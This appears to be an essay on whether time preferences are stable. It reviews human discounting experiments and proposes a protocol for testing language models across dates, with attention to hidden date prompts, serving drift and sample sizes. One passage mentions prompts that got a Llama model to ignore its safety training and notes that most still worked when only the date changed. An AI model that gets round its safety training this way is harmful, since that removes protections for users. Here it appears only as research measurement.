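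On the first Tuesday, 47 per cent took the sooner payment when it was immediate, compared with 38 or 39 per cent for the more distant pairs. Single-session experiments commonly find this pattern. The lower figures hardly changed as each pair came closer, going from 38 to 41 per cent, from 39 to 37 and from 38 to 39, although present bias predicts that they will rise. Individuals changed their answers between the first Tuesday and the last possible moment, but 44 of the changes were towards the sooner payment and 42 towards the later one.

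In a second experiment, Read and colleagues offered 201 Americans an Amazon gift certificate worth $20 in three weeks or one worth $21 in five weeks. Three weeks later, the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again, and the $20 certificate would now arrive within an hour. Nineteen people switched to the sooner certificate and 20 to the later one.

Of the 65 participants who chose hypothetically and received nothing, 11 changed their answer, compared with 14 of the 76 who were sure to get the certificate they picked. The samples are small, but hypothetical answers did not appear less stable than real ones.

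When Read and colleagues presented these results, some supporters of hyperbolic discounting objected that people had remembered their first answers and repeated them. Read and colleagues reply that many people did not repeat their answers, and that those who changed were as likely to become more patient as less patient. This is a fairly good reply. Memory could reduce the number of people who changed, but it is hard to see why it would hide a tendency in one direction among those who did.

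The participants' explanations suggest that many switches to the immediate certificate had little to do with impatience. One woman switched because she had realised that her husband's birthday was coming up. Another had just given notice at her job and was short of money.

Giné, Goldberg and colleagues (2016), in *Revising Commitments*, found a similar balance with much larger sums. They asked husbands and wives in rural Malawi to divide 2,000 kwacha, about a month's wages, between two dates 30 days apart by placing 20 tokens in two dishes. Participants made five choices in which the first date was the next day and five in which it was two months later, with returns for waiting of 10 to 100 per cent. The researchers returned to 661 people between two and 16 days before their first payment, laid out each person's original division of the tokens and asked for a new one beside it.

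Even with their old answer in front of them, 65 per cent of people changed it. Of these, 52 per cent moved money to the sooner date and 48 per cent to the later one. There was still some present bias. The researchers chose the day of each return visit at random, and people they visited within six days of the payment moved about 125 kwacha more towards the sooner date than people they visited earlier.

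Giné and colleagues also noticed that random answers can look like present bias. Someone who places the tokens at random might put 12 on the sooner date when the dates are near but only six when they are distant, so he appears to be more impatient about the present. When the researchers come back, he chooses at random again. Random choices average ten tokens, so he will probably put more than six on the sooner date and seem to have given in to temptation, as his first answers predicted. To avoid this, Giné and colleagues measured each person's present bias without using the choice they later let that person revise. People with more present bias by this measure still moved more money to the sooner date, but the link disappeared among those who had responded more strongly to the return on waiting when the dates were distant.

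Halevy's design is open to the same problem because x2 is part of two comparisons. If a student's true switching point is always $104 but she mistakenly switches at $102 on the list for weeks 4 and 5, her answers are $104, $102 and $104. A present-biased student would give the same answers. Even the three students who fitted the model may have done so by accident.

### Rewards that people can't save

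All these experiments used money or something close to it. Because people can save or borrow money, some economists think researchers should ask about experiences instead. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had people make choices about money and about when to work. Halevy reports that they found time inconsistency in the choices about work but not in those about money.

If that result holds, experiments with money miss much of people's inconsistency. Halevy doubts the result because the choices about work and money differed in other ways. Participants made their first choices about work in the laboratory and their later ones online. The earlier and later choices also had unequal chances of counting, and people's answers in this kind of task are sensitive to risk. Augenblick and colleagues equalized these chances in a replication, and the change in choices about work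 was then significant only at high interest rates. The replication was still less convenient for people who made choices about money online. They had to visit the laboratory soon afterwards to collect the money, while people who made choices about work did not have to come in until the end.

*Choice reversal without temptation* (Casari and Dragone, 2015) tested people's preferences about when to hear an annoying noise. Participants came to three sessions two weeks apart and had to listen to the noise for 20 minutes at one of them, for a fixed fee of €30. At the first session they ranked the three dates, which gave them a 60 per cent chance of their favourite date and a 10 per cent chance of their least favourite. At the second session, those who had not yet heard the noise ranked the remaining two dates again.

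Somebody who discounts the future, with or without present bias, should want to put off an unpleasant task for as long as possible, and should still want to two weeks later. Temptation therefore can't explain the changes of mind that were common in this experiment. Discounting also can't explain why about two thirds of the participants wanted to hear the noise straight away, perhaps to get it over with. Casari and Dragone think that uncertainty about the future and new information had a lot to do with these choices.

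### The same question a year later

The experiments so far mostly test whether people keep to a plan for fixed dates. *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (Meier and Sprenger, 2015) tested time invariance over a much longer period. In 2007 and 2008, the researchers gave identical lists of choices between a sooner and a later payment to low-income people who came to a Boston centre for free help with their tax returns. The later payment was always $50, and the sooner one ranged from $49 down to $14. The lists covered a one-month wait starting that day, a six-month wait starting that day, and a one-month wait starting in six months. One person in ten received by post the payment they had picked in one of their 22 choices.

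As a group, the participants in the two years answered almost identically. The estimate of β was about 0.71 in both years, and the monthly δ was about 0.95. But a group's answers can stay the same even if individual members change theirs, and most of the people in the two samples were different.

Meier and Sprenger could compare individuals' answers across years only for the 203 people who took part in both years and never switched more than once on a list. They gave the same answer to 73 per cent of the questions in 2007 and 2008. About half of all answers favoured the later payment, so unrelated answers would have agreed roughly half the time. The correlation between the two years' answers was 0.46. On any one list, 43 per cent of people had the same switching point in both years, and 29 per cent did on all three lists.

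The estimates calculated from the lists were less stable than the answers. The correlation between the two years was 0.36 for individual estimates of β and 0.25 for δ. Each estimate combines answers from several lists, so it also combines their errors.

The lists may also have made some people look more stable than they were. In the full sample, 23 per cent of participants never chose the later payment and 16 per cent never chose the sooner one. These participants could have become considerably more or less patient without changing any of their answers.

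It is also unclear whether the people who didn't return would have been as consistent. Only 250 of the 890 people who took part in 2007 did so again, compared with 130 of 149 in Halevy's experiment and 240 of 256 in Nigeria. The 203 people in the main analysis were older than the others and had higher incomes, though their answers in 2007 were not clearly more or less patient.

Unlike the Nigerian households, the Bostonians did not seem to change their answers because of money trouble. Meier and Sprenger had their tax records, and many of their incomes had changed a lot. Yet income, unemployment, family size and tax refunds, along with traits such as age and education, explained at most 8 per cent of the variation in how people's answers changed. A tax return may be too coarse a record, since it would not show whether someone was short of cash on the day they answered.

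More frequent measurements suggest that preferences can shift in less than a year. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, describes a study with Michael Kuhn and Steven Holloway that surveyed the same people repeatedly over several weeks. They found that how much each person discounted the future varied systematically, which Wiegand warns a single measurement can conceal. According to Meier and Sprenger, an older Danish study that questioned 97 people more than once also found little sign of stability.

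### How much of the change is noise

The table shows why there is no single figure for how often people change their minds. It covers the experiments in which people chose twice between the same two dates.

| Experiment | Time between answers | Form of the answer | Changed their answer | Share of changes towards the sooner date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and colleagues, gift certificates | 3 weeks | One choice | 19% | 49% |
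| Janssens and colleagues | 2 months | 10 vouchers | 44% | 72% |
| Halevy, main experiment | 4 weeks | 12-line list | 52% | 61% |
| Giné and colleagues | 6 to 8 weeks | 20 tokens | 65% | 52% |

More people changed their answers in experiments that let them express a preference more finely. The experiments differ in many other ways, but some pattern like this is almost inevitable, because moving one token out of 20 counts as a change, while a person facing a single choice has to switch options. Comparing rates of change is therefore of little use unless the experiments use the same form of answer.

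The direction of the changes is more informative. If two answers differ only by chance, a move towards the sooner date is as likely as a move towards the later one. The results for the gift certificates and for Malawi are close to an even split, and Halevy's is compatible with one. Something other than chance must have affected the Nigerian participants, because their result isn't compatible with an even split. An even split doesn't prove the changes were noise, though, because some people may have had unexpected bills while others had unexpected income.

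A little noise would be enough to produce the changes in Boston. Suppose everyone's preferences stayed the same, but each answer had a 16 per cent chance of being a mistake. Two answers to the same question would then differ 27 per cent of the time (2 × 0.16 × 0.84), which is the share that actually differed.

Meier and Sprenger reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed simulation. Their simulated participants had fixed preferences but sometimes made errors, most often when the two options were close in value. With an error rate near those in other studies, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.45, almost the same as the 0.46 in the real data.

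This match is less convincing than it looks. More than 99 per cent of the imaginary participants switched back and forth within a list, while only 14 per cent of the real ones did. Real people seem to pick one switching point per list, so their errors probably affect whole lists rather than single lines. The imaginary participants also all had the same preferences. Real people's preferences differ a great deal, and if those differences lasted, the same error rate would produce a correlation above 0.45, which would leave room for some real change in preferences.

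Psychologists face the same difficulty with personality. Scores for broad traits, which combine answers to hundreds of questions, correlate at 0.6 to 0.8 over time. For single questions or small sets of them, the correlation is about 0.2 to 0.3. Compared with that lower range, the correlation of 0.46 between choices about money made a year apart is high.

None of these experiments asked people an identical question twice on the same day, which would be the most direct way to measure the noise. The test might not work well on people anyway, because they would remember their first answer. Without it, the 27 per cent of answers that changed in Boston is only an upper limit on the share that changed because preferences on the lists had shifted, and the true share could be much smaller.

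## How to ask a model twice

The missing test is easy to run on a model. With memory off, a researcher can ask the same question hundreds of times in an afternoon and count how often the answers disagree. It is harder to use a later session to test the effect of time, because a model pinned to one version doesn't change between sessions, while Halevy's students lived through the weeks between theirs.

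### When a second date adds nothing

Suppose a model has no memory, isn't told the date, and runs on a system that its provider doesn't change. In week 0, a researcher sends it the list that compares $100 now with various amounts in a week, and records the switching point, x1. In week 4, the researcher measures x2.1, the switching point for payments in weeks 4 and 5. Week 4 is now "now" and week 5 is "in a week", so the researcher sends exactly the same text. The model's weights are also the same, so it computes the same probabilities, and x2.1 can differ from x1 only by chance.

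Time invariance therefore holds however patient or impatient the model is, so by Halevy's theorem, time consistency holds if and only if stationarity does. If the model switches at $106 on the first list and at $101 on the list for weeks 4 and 5, the researcher can work out in week 0 what it will do later. When week 4 arrives, the model will switch at $106 for those weeks too, and will refuse to wait for the $103 it had earlier preferred. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) applies the theorem similarly to groups of people. It shows that a group's preferences are consistent but not stationary, and concludes that they cannot be time invariant.

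Testing at a single point in time would have misclassified about a third of Halevy's students, but it is enough for a model with no memory and no date. Using such a test to predict that a person will break a plan requires an assumption about how they will answer later, while for this kind of model it requires only that nobody changes the system. Existing tests of models already work this way. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) counts a model as a hyperbolic discounter if it takes the smaller reward when that reward is immediate but the larger one when both are far away. In one prompt from *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), the model makes one choice and then, in a second scenario, chooses between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Because both scenarios are in the same prompt, the first answer can influence the second, even though the instructions tell the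 model to treat them separately. Running each scenario in its own session avoids this problem.

The conclusion also depends on how the researcher describes the payments. Suppose the question is about $100 on 29 June or $105 on 6 July, and the model still can't tell today's date. The text is again the same in week 0 and week 4, but now x2 and x2.1 must agree, so the model is automatically time consistent. Nothing in its input shows that the first payment has become immediate, so it can't respond to that change. A researcher could thus guarantee time invariance by writing "now" and "in a week", or time consistency by writing calendar dates, without learning anything about the model. To test both conditions, the prompt must include the payment dates and the current date.

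Searches in December 2026 found no published study that gave a model all three lists on two dates. The protocol below is therefore a proposal that combines Halevy's design with methods that researchers have used separately on models.

### What can carry time into the answers

Asking a model the same question on two dates is informative only if something that can affect its answers has changed in between. Five main things could change, and a researcher can vary each while holding the others fixed.

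| What differs | How to hold it fixed | How to vary it alone |
|---|---|---|
| The current date in the prompt | Set it to one date, or remove it | On one day, send prompts that differ only in the date |
| Earlier answers | Start a new session with memory off | Add a saved record of earlier answers and keep the date the same |
| News and search results | Turn search off | Paste in articles saved in week 0 or week 4 |
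| The serving system | Run the model on one's own computers with fixed settings | Send an identical prompt, with a fixed date, at different times |
| The model version | Request a pinned version | Send identical prompts to both versions on the same day |

A model often receives the current date even if the researcher never typed it. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, the interface that other programs use to send a model questions. The model gave the right date, even after Willison supplied his own system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes a system prompt that gives Claude the current date in the company's web and mobile apps, and adds that updates to this prompt don't apply to the API. Someone who asks a question in the app in June and through the API in July has therefore changed the system prompt as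 well as the month. According to a later version of the page, Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt for each current model, the one used in some chats with web search turned off. A researcher can't rely on the published text to know what a model received.

Models that people download and run themselves can have the same problem. Each comes with a chat template, the code that arranges the system prompt and the user's message into the model's input, and many templates insert the date from the computer's clock. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, checked 11 widely used tools for testing models, and none held this date constant by default. They also looked at 16 papers that used models with such templates. Of these, 10 reported the temperature or a similar setting and 13 reported the type of processor, but none reported the date.

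The date affects answers even to questions that have nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues gave six models benchmark questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, always taking the most likely token so that repeated runs were identical. When they changed only the date, to another day in 2024–2026, a median of 6.6 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3 per cent. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024 and found no pattern in which dates raised scores. A date moved scores in the same direction for two models, or for two sets of questions, 51 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce.

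These questions have right answers, so the percentages may not carry over to choices about money. But they show that a date can affect a choice by telling the model how far away a payment is, and that the characters in the date can also change a close decision for no sensible reason. If x2 and x2.1 differ when the date changes from 1 June to 29 June, either effect could be responsible. The remedy is to use many pairs of dates, with the two dates in each pair four weeks apart. Arbitrary effects should mostly cancel across the pairs, while a real response to the payment coming closer should appear in most of them.

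*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) warns that a model may fill in background facts that the researcher left out. For example, it might take a date near the end of the month to mean that rent is due, and its answers would then resemble those of agent (b), whose patience fell for that reason. Using many pairs that start on different days of the month also lets the researcher check whether this happens.

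Showing a model its earlier answers carries the opposite risk, because it can make the model look more stable than it is. Lin points out that an answer already in the conversation influences what the model writes next, so later agreement may reflect only the tendency of a conversation to stay coherent. Interviewers in Nigeria and Malawi also showed people their earlier decisions, but they could use only decisions people had really made. With a model, a researcher can also insert a false record in which the model appears to have chosen the option it usually rejects. If the model sticks to the false answer as often as to the true one, its consistency comes from the record.

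A person who changes a choice after reading about rising inflation may still have consistent preferences, and Strack and Taubinsky showed how hard it is to rule this out when people learn things between two dates. With a model, the researcher can save the week-4 news articles and compare answers with and without them while keeping the date fixed. If the articles alone produce the change, the passage of time isn't needed to explain it.

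The serving system is the hardest part to control because researchers can't see most of it. Żatuchin (2026) notes in *The Dice Roll Method*, a protocol for repeating questions to models, that a provider can change how it groups requests, how precisely it stores the weights or where it routes a question without changing the version name. When Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o every three hours for about three months, the quality of the answers varied in daily and weekly cycles. So results from a Monday morning and a Saturday night might differ even if there was no lasting change in between. Spacing sessions four weeks apart keeps the weekday the same, and the researcher should keep the hours the same too.

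Some settings are visible but easy to overlook. In *Sparks of Rationality*, turning reasoning on or off changed how one small model, Qwen3-8B, traded money against delay. If a provider changed the default amount of reasoning between June and July, the model could seem more or less patient in July.

### Real waiting or a simulated date

A researcher can write a later date in the prompt instead of waiting four weeks. Whether the written date is a fair substitute for the wait depends on who controls the model's input.

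A researcher who runs the model can set the date in its template to 29 June instead of waiting for that day. The two are exactly equivalent, because the model has the same weights and receives the same characters either way. Zahran and colleagues recommend setting the date this way for ordinary tests and reporting it alongside the other settings.

When a provider runs the model, the simulated date may contradict a hidden date the provider has added to the prompt. In the forum post *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer describes telling four models in February 2026 to behave as though the date were the 6th. When asked for the date, three gave the 6th. GPT-5 mini gave the 12th, the date OpenAI had inserted, and explained that the instructions conflicted and that it had followed OpenAI's. The developer shows only one reply from each model, so the post doesn't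 establish how common the problem is.

Even a model that accepts the date might treat the question as role-play. Told to behave as though it were 29 June, it might answer as a character who has waited four weeks. Writing about people often shows them as impatient for immediate money, so the character might take the $100 when the model would have recommended waiting. Dates far from the present can also make models less accurate. Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that reduced accuracy most, and some, including ones in 1941 and 3846, lowered two Llama models' accuracy by up to 36.5 percentage points. Much of the loss came from the models refusing to answer, often because they questioned the date. No date in 2024–2026 caused a statistically significant loss, so simulating a wait of four weeks is much safer than simulating one of forty years.

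The best design combines the two methods. The researcher prepares one set of prompts dated 1 June and another dated 29 June, then runs both sets on the real 1 June and again on the real 29 June. Comparing the two sets on the same day shows the effect of the date in the prompt. Comparing the same set across the two days shows whether the system has changed or whether it matters that the date is true. If answers differ only between the two days, and answers to unrelated questions also change, the provider has probably changed something. If the unrelated answers stay the same, a conflict with a hidden date or role-play becomes more likely.

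### The prompts

A prompt for the first list might read:

> Today's date is 1 June 2027. A user can receive one of two payments and asks you to choose. Both payments are certain, and the user keeps the money.
>
> Option A: $100 on 1 June 2027.
> Option B: $105 on 8 June 2027.
>
> Reply with the letter of one option.

The later amount runs from $99 to $110 in one-dollar steps, as on Halevy's lists. Only the dates differ between the three lists.

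| Switching point | "Today's date" | Sooner payment | Later payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 June 2027 | $100 on 1 June | $99 to $110 on 8 June |
| x2 | 1 June 2027 | $100 on 29 June | $99 to $110 on 6 July |
| x2.1 | 29 June 2027 | $100 on 29 June | $99 to $110 on 6 July |

The prompts for x2 and x2.1 are identical except for the first sentence. The options never include the word "today", because adding it for x2.1 would create a second difference between the prompts. Without that word, a model might fail to connect the first sentence to the options, so the researcher should ask in separate sessions how many days remain until each payment. If the model often gets this wrong, equal switching points could mean only that it ignored the date.

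Both payments are "certain" because a model that doubted the later one would answer like agent (c), who distrusted the researcher. The researcher could also specify the user's income, debts and plans, but Lin describes a trade-off in adding detail. A model given too little may carry out some other task, such as calculating expected value when the researcher meant to measure attitudes to risk. If the prompt includes too much, the answer shows only how well the model follows instructions. For example, stating that the user has no urgent need for cash would probably raise the share of patient answers on every list, and could hide the difference the researcher is looking for.

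**Sessions.** Each choice gets its own session, with memory and search off. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* instead puts eight choices in one prompt, with a sooner payment that falls from 20 cents to 13 and a later payment fixed at 20. This is quicker and closer to what Halevy's students saw. But a model that has just written "A" three times may continue the pattern, and a switch could come from the layout of the list. Asking about each amount separately also gives a choice probability for each one. The switching point is then the sooner payment at which the model picks the later payment half the time.

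*EconEvals* (2025) uses single choices of this kind. For a one-month delay, it tests amounts from $100.10 to $105.00 in ten-cent steps. For longer delays, up to five years, the steps are coarser. This makes 240 questions, and a model answers each one 20 times, for a total of 4,800 answers.

As an extra measure, a researcher can ask outright what later payment would be as good as $100 now. This takes fewer questions, but models' numerical answers often contradict one another, and the researcher should compare them only with direct answers from the other date. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models what a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, then $10 should make that person indifferent to swapping them. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single set of underlying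 values can faithfully summarise the models' answers. Prices also conflict with choices. The post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports 25,920 queries to four models, which often chose a safe gamble over a risky one but put a higher price on the risky one in a separate session.

**Order and labels.** Half the prompts should list the sooner payment first, and half of each group should use other labels, such as X and Y. Later sections report how much these details can matter. Averaging over the order can hide a position bias. A model that always picks the first option will choose the later payment exactly half the time, on every line and on both dates, so it will look indifferent and perfectly stable. The researcher therefore also needs to report order stability, which is how often the model chooses the same payment after the options are swapped. *Temporal Preference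 Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* notes that this limits how large the bias can be. If 92 per cent of choices stay the same after a swap, position can favour one option by at most 8 percentage points.

The test should include some **anchor questions**, which can reveal a change in the system. They should have nothing to do with money or delay, and should go to the model on both dates with the same fixed date in the prompt. The most useful are those the model answers each way about half the time, because a small change in the system shifts those answers most. A change that moves an even choice from 50 to 55 per cent would move a 95 per cent choice only to about 96. The undated question about "now" and "in a week" is also a good anchor. By the argument above, its answers can't change unless the system does, provided that the model receives no date. A quick way to check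 this is to ask the model for today's date, as Willison did.

**Records.** *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends recording the provider, the exact model version, the date of each query, the temperature and similar settings, and the full prompts and raw answers. For this test, the researcher should also record the hour, the reasoning setting and any date that the software inserted, and decide in advance what counts as an answer. If refusals become more common in week 4 and the analysis drops them without reporting it, the remaining answers may suggest a change in patience that didn't happen.

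### What stands in for payment

Halevy paid students so that they would choose as they would in ordinary life, but there is no obvious way to give a model the same incentive. Payment may not matter much for people. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) compared real and hypothetical payments over one and six months and, as its title indicates, found that people's preferences were the same. Its design allowed for the difference to be largest when one option was available today. But a person answering a hypothetical question can imagine spending the money, so we can't infer from this result what a model is doing when it picks $100.

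The model could read the question in at least three ways. It may be predicting what a typical person would choose, as the chatbot in the first section claimed to be doing. It may be advising a user who will receive the money. Or it may be choosing for itself, which is the hardest to interpret because it has nothing to buy. All three readings could produce the answer "A", but their switching points may differ. For example, a model could predict that most people would take the $100 and still advise a user to wait. The prompt above asks for a choice on a user's behalf because people already ask models for financial advice and because this specifies who receives the money. Whichever reading the researcher picks, the wording has to be the same on both dates.

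Letting the model manage a small real or simulated budget would give its choice consequences. The chosen payment would arrive on the chosen date and pay for later steps of the task. Promising the model a reward wouldn't achieve this, because the promise is only more text. However, the budget test would no longer measure a stated preference, and it might give different results.

Halevy's difficulty with paying for two answers to one question does not arise with a model, because the model is not paid. A model asked in separate sessions, with memory off, has no earlier answer to balance against the new one.

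A question with a right answer replaces the incentive to pay attention. *EconEvals* includes a version of its test with interest rates from 1 to 20 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, $100 now is worth $105 in a year, so the model should turn down $103 and $104 and accept $106 and $107. A model that fails either can't do the arithmetic that a switching point depends on or isn't doing it. Passing the test shows that a model can compare the sums, but not that it does so when the prompt gives no rate.

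Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, treat a trait in a model as a systematic pattern in its answers and make no claim about an inner state. This definition is enough for testing stability. If a pattern in a model's advice shifts between June and July, the shift matters to the people receiving the advice, whether or not the pattern reflects a preference.

### Telling change from noise

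Suppose a model chooses the later payment 90 per cent of the time on a given question. Two identical runs will disagree 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A researcher who asks 100 such questions in June and again in July, and gets a different answer to 18 of them, has found no sign that the model's preferences changed.

The comparison that matters is between disagreement across dates and disagreement within a date. Let p be the probability of choosing the later payment on the first date and q the probability on the second. Two answers from different dates disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers from the same date disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) on the first date and 2q(1 − q) on the second. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

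(p − q)²

so any excess disagreement between dates reflects a change in the probabilities. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, answers disagree 82 per cent of the time between dates and 18 per cent within them, and the excess is 64 points. But squaring makes small changes almost invisible. If the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the disagreement is 50 per cent between dates and averages 49 per cent within them. On a single line, it is better to compare the two proportions directly.

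The squared measure is more useful across many questions, because changes in opposite directions would cancel in a simple average. If disagreement averages 20 per cent between dates and 16 per cent within them, the excess is 0.04. Its square root gives a typical shift of 20 percentage points per question, even if the overall share of patient answers hasn't changed. Such cancelling is common. In the tests by Zahran and colleagues, overall accuracy typically differed by only 2.3 percentage points between two dates, although almost three times that share of answers had switched between right and wrong.

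Human choices show a similar pattern. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) reports that 142 people chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries twice. On more than half the pairs, over 30 per cent of people changed their answer, but the more popular option changed on only four pairs. If everyone had a fixed 82 per cent chance of picking their favourite each time, about 30 per cent of answers would change. So people could change their answers this often even if their preferences stayed the same, because they don't always choose the option they prefer.

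Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues applied this comparison to GPT-5.1 over one week in December 2025. Each day they ran three sets of multiple-choice questions twice, with the temperature at zero. The two scores for each set were identical every day, but scores varied by up to 4 per cent between days, so noise within a day can't explain the variation. The researchers attribute it to the date that OpenAI inserts, which is plausible given their results from changing only the date in other models. But the GPT-5.1 test can't distinguish the effect of the date from that of any change to OpenAI's systems during the week, because either could make scores differ between days.

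### How many answers

To detect a change from p to q, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of answers needed on each date:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change if it is real. For a move from 50 to 60 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 answers on each occasion.

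| Share choosing the later payment, first date | Second date | Answers needed on each date (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 70% | 90 |
| 90% | 80% | 195 |
| 90% | 95% | 430 |

By the same formula, with the 20 repeats in *EconEvals*, a change on a single line would have to be nearly 40 points to be detected reliably. The design would therefore need more repeats to measure change over time. This isn't a flaw in the original study, which ran on one date and pooled its answers over many amounts.

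A sensible plan is to run a pilot with 20 answers per line, find an amount at which the model is close to evenly split, and then collect 400 new answers at that amount for each list, 100 for each combination of order and labels. The pilot answers should stay out of the comparison, because a line that came out at exactly 50 per cent in the pilot did so partly by luck and will tend to move away from 50 per cent later even if the model hasn't changed. Such selection can have a large effect. Zahran and colleagues took 786 prompts that had all succeeded in getting a Llama model to ignore its safety training under one date. Under eight other dates, between 68 and 85 per cent of them still worked.

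The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which they may not be. Lin warns against treating 1,000 replies from one model as 1,000 participants. Those replies are evidence of how one model responds to one prompt, not of how it would respond to another wording or how other models behave. Even for that one prompt, answers collected in the same hour may share some quirk of the serving system. If a researcher collects answers in batches of 40 and the correlation within a batch is only 0.02, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.02, or 1.78, from 385 to about 685. Many small batches spread over several days are therefore better than one large batch.

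Setting the temperature to zero makes repeats nearly always agree, but it hides the probabilities instead of stabilising them. If the probability of an answer fell from 51 to 49 per cent, the model's answer would reverse, while a fall from 95 to 55 per cent would not change it. Lin adds that the setting with the most repeatable answers may also be the least like ordinary use. A better option is available when the researcher runs the model and it answers with a single letter and no reasoning. The software can then report the probability of each letter, so one run gives p with no sampling noise.

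Finding no difference doesn't prove that the preference is stable. With 385 answers on each date and a share near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 7 points either side of the observed difference. If each extra dollar raises the share choosing the later payment by 20 points, those 7 points correspond to a 35-cent change in the switching point. A researcher who decided beforehand that a change of less than 50 cents is unimportant could then report that the preference was stable for that purpose.

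### Test-retest reliability for a model

Psychologists usually measure stability over time by test-retest reliability. They give a group of people the same test twice and correlate the scores. Lin gives 0.70 to 0.90 as a common benchmark for human tests, and a well-known personality questionnaire reaches 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks. Low reliability limits what a test can predict. If a test's reliability is 0.40, its correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of 0.40, or about 0.63.

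A correlation of this kind can't be calculated for a single model, because it needs respondents who differ from one another. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports correlations of 0.716 to 0.931 for people, but for models it reports how much the scores varied over 100 separate runs. That variation measures noise between runs, which can be low in both June and July even if the model's answers change between the two months.

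A researcher could instead correlate a model's answers across many questions, but the result depends heavily on which questions they pick. For brand recommendations, Żatuchin measures reliability as the variance between questions divided by the sum of that variance and the noise, after dividing the noise by the number of runs averaged. With five runs, reliability was 0.96 across 250 different questions but only 0.27 across five wordings of a single question. Very different questions get very different answers, so a little noise hardly changes their ranking. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the method, and an earlier version of the paper contained results from synthetic data, which the current version corrects. But the contrast would hold for any measure of this kind.

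A high correlation can also hide changes in a model's answers to choice lists. Suppose a model choosing between $100 now and a larger payment later switches to the later payment at $105 for a one-week delay and $160 for a five-year delay in June, but at $108 and $170 in July. Across a range of delays, the two months' switching points would correlate almost perfectly, even though the extra payment required for a week's wait has risen by 60 per cent. Reporting each list's change in dollars with its confidence interval, alongside the disagreement among answers given on the same date, would reveal such changes.

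## What single-session tests show about models

Most studies of how models discount future money have tested them on a single date. These tests show how patient a model seems and whether its answers that day are consistent with each other, but not whether its preferences last. If a model shows no consistent trade-off in one session, there is little point in testing whether the trade-off is the same a month later.

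The first studies used models that are now several generations old. Goli and Singh (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choices between sooner and later rewards, and tested whether asking in another language, such as German or Mandarin, changed the answers. Ross and colleagues (2024) found that models discounted the future more strongly than people did. In some newer results, models appear far more patient than people, although a different method can reverse that finding for the same model.

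### Fitting a curve to choices against money now

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's choices to find the later amount the model would choose half the time. Dividing $1,000 by that amount gives the discount factor for the delay.

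Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether an exponential or a hyperbolic function fit each model's discount factors better. For GPT-4o, the hyperbolic function fit closely and the exponential fit poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic function's error shrank as general ability rose, while the exponential's error grew. The researchers excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so this trend does not cover them. The experiment is part of their wider argument that models have coherent values, which the next section discusses.

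They also conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but a hyperbolic curve doesn't establish that, because the weight depends on the discount rate, k. A hyperbolic discounter values a dollar in five years at about 62 cents if k is 0.01 per month, and at about 3 cents if k is 0.5.

The sooner payment was always immediate, so the fitted curve predicts a violation of stationarity, but the experiment didn't test for one. Suppose a model gives up $1,000 now only for at least $1,100 in one month or $1,150 in two. If its choices are consistent, it should be indifferent between those two later payments, which means it accepts 10 per cent for the first month of waiting and only 4.5 per cent for the second. But if asked to choose directly between payments in one month and in two, it might again choose the sooner one unless the later one was 10 per cent larger. Cohen and colleagues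 reported a similar pattern in people.

### Interest rates for 16 models

*EconEvals* turns a model's choices between $100 now and a larger sum later into an annual interest rate. The model chooses on behalf of a user and explains its choice. Each question has 20 runs, half of which reverse the order of the options.

A perfectly consistent chooser with an interest rate of 5 per cent would reject every one-year offer below about $105 and accept every offer above it. A graph of how often it chose the later payment at each amount would be a single step from zero to one. The researchers try many interest rates and keep the one whose step is closest to the model's actual curve. The reliability score is 1 minus the area between that step and the curve, measured as a share of the whole graph. If a model chose at random over a fifth of the amounts and perfectly consistently elsewhere, that area would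 be 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, and its reliability would be 0.9.

The table shows the rate that best fits all four delays together, the rate for each delay alone, and the overall reliability score.

| Model | All delays | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 0.87 |
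| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 0.82 |
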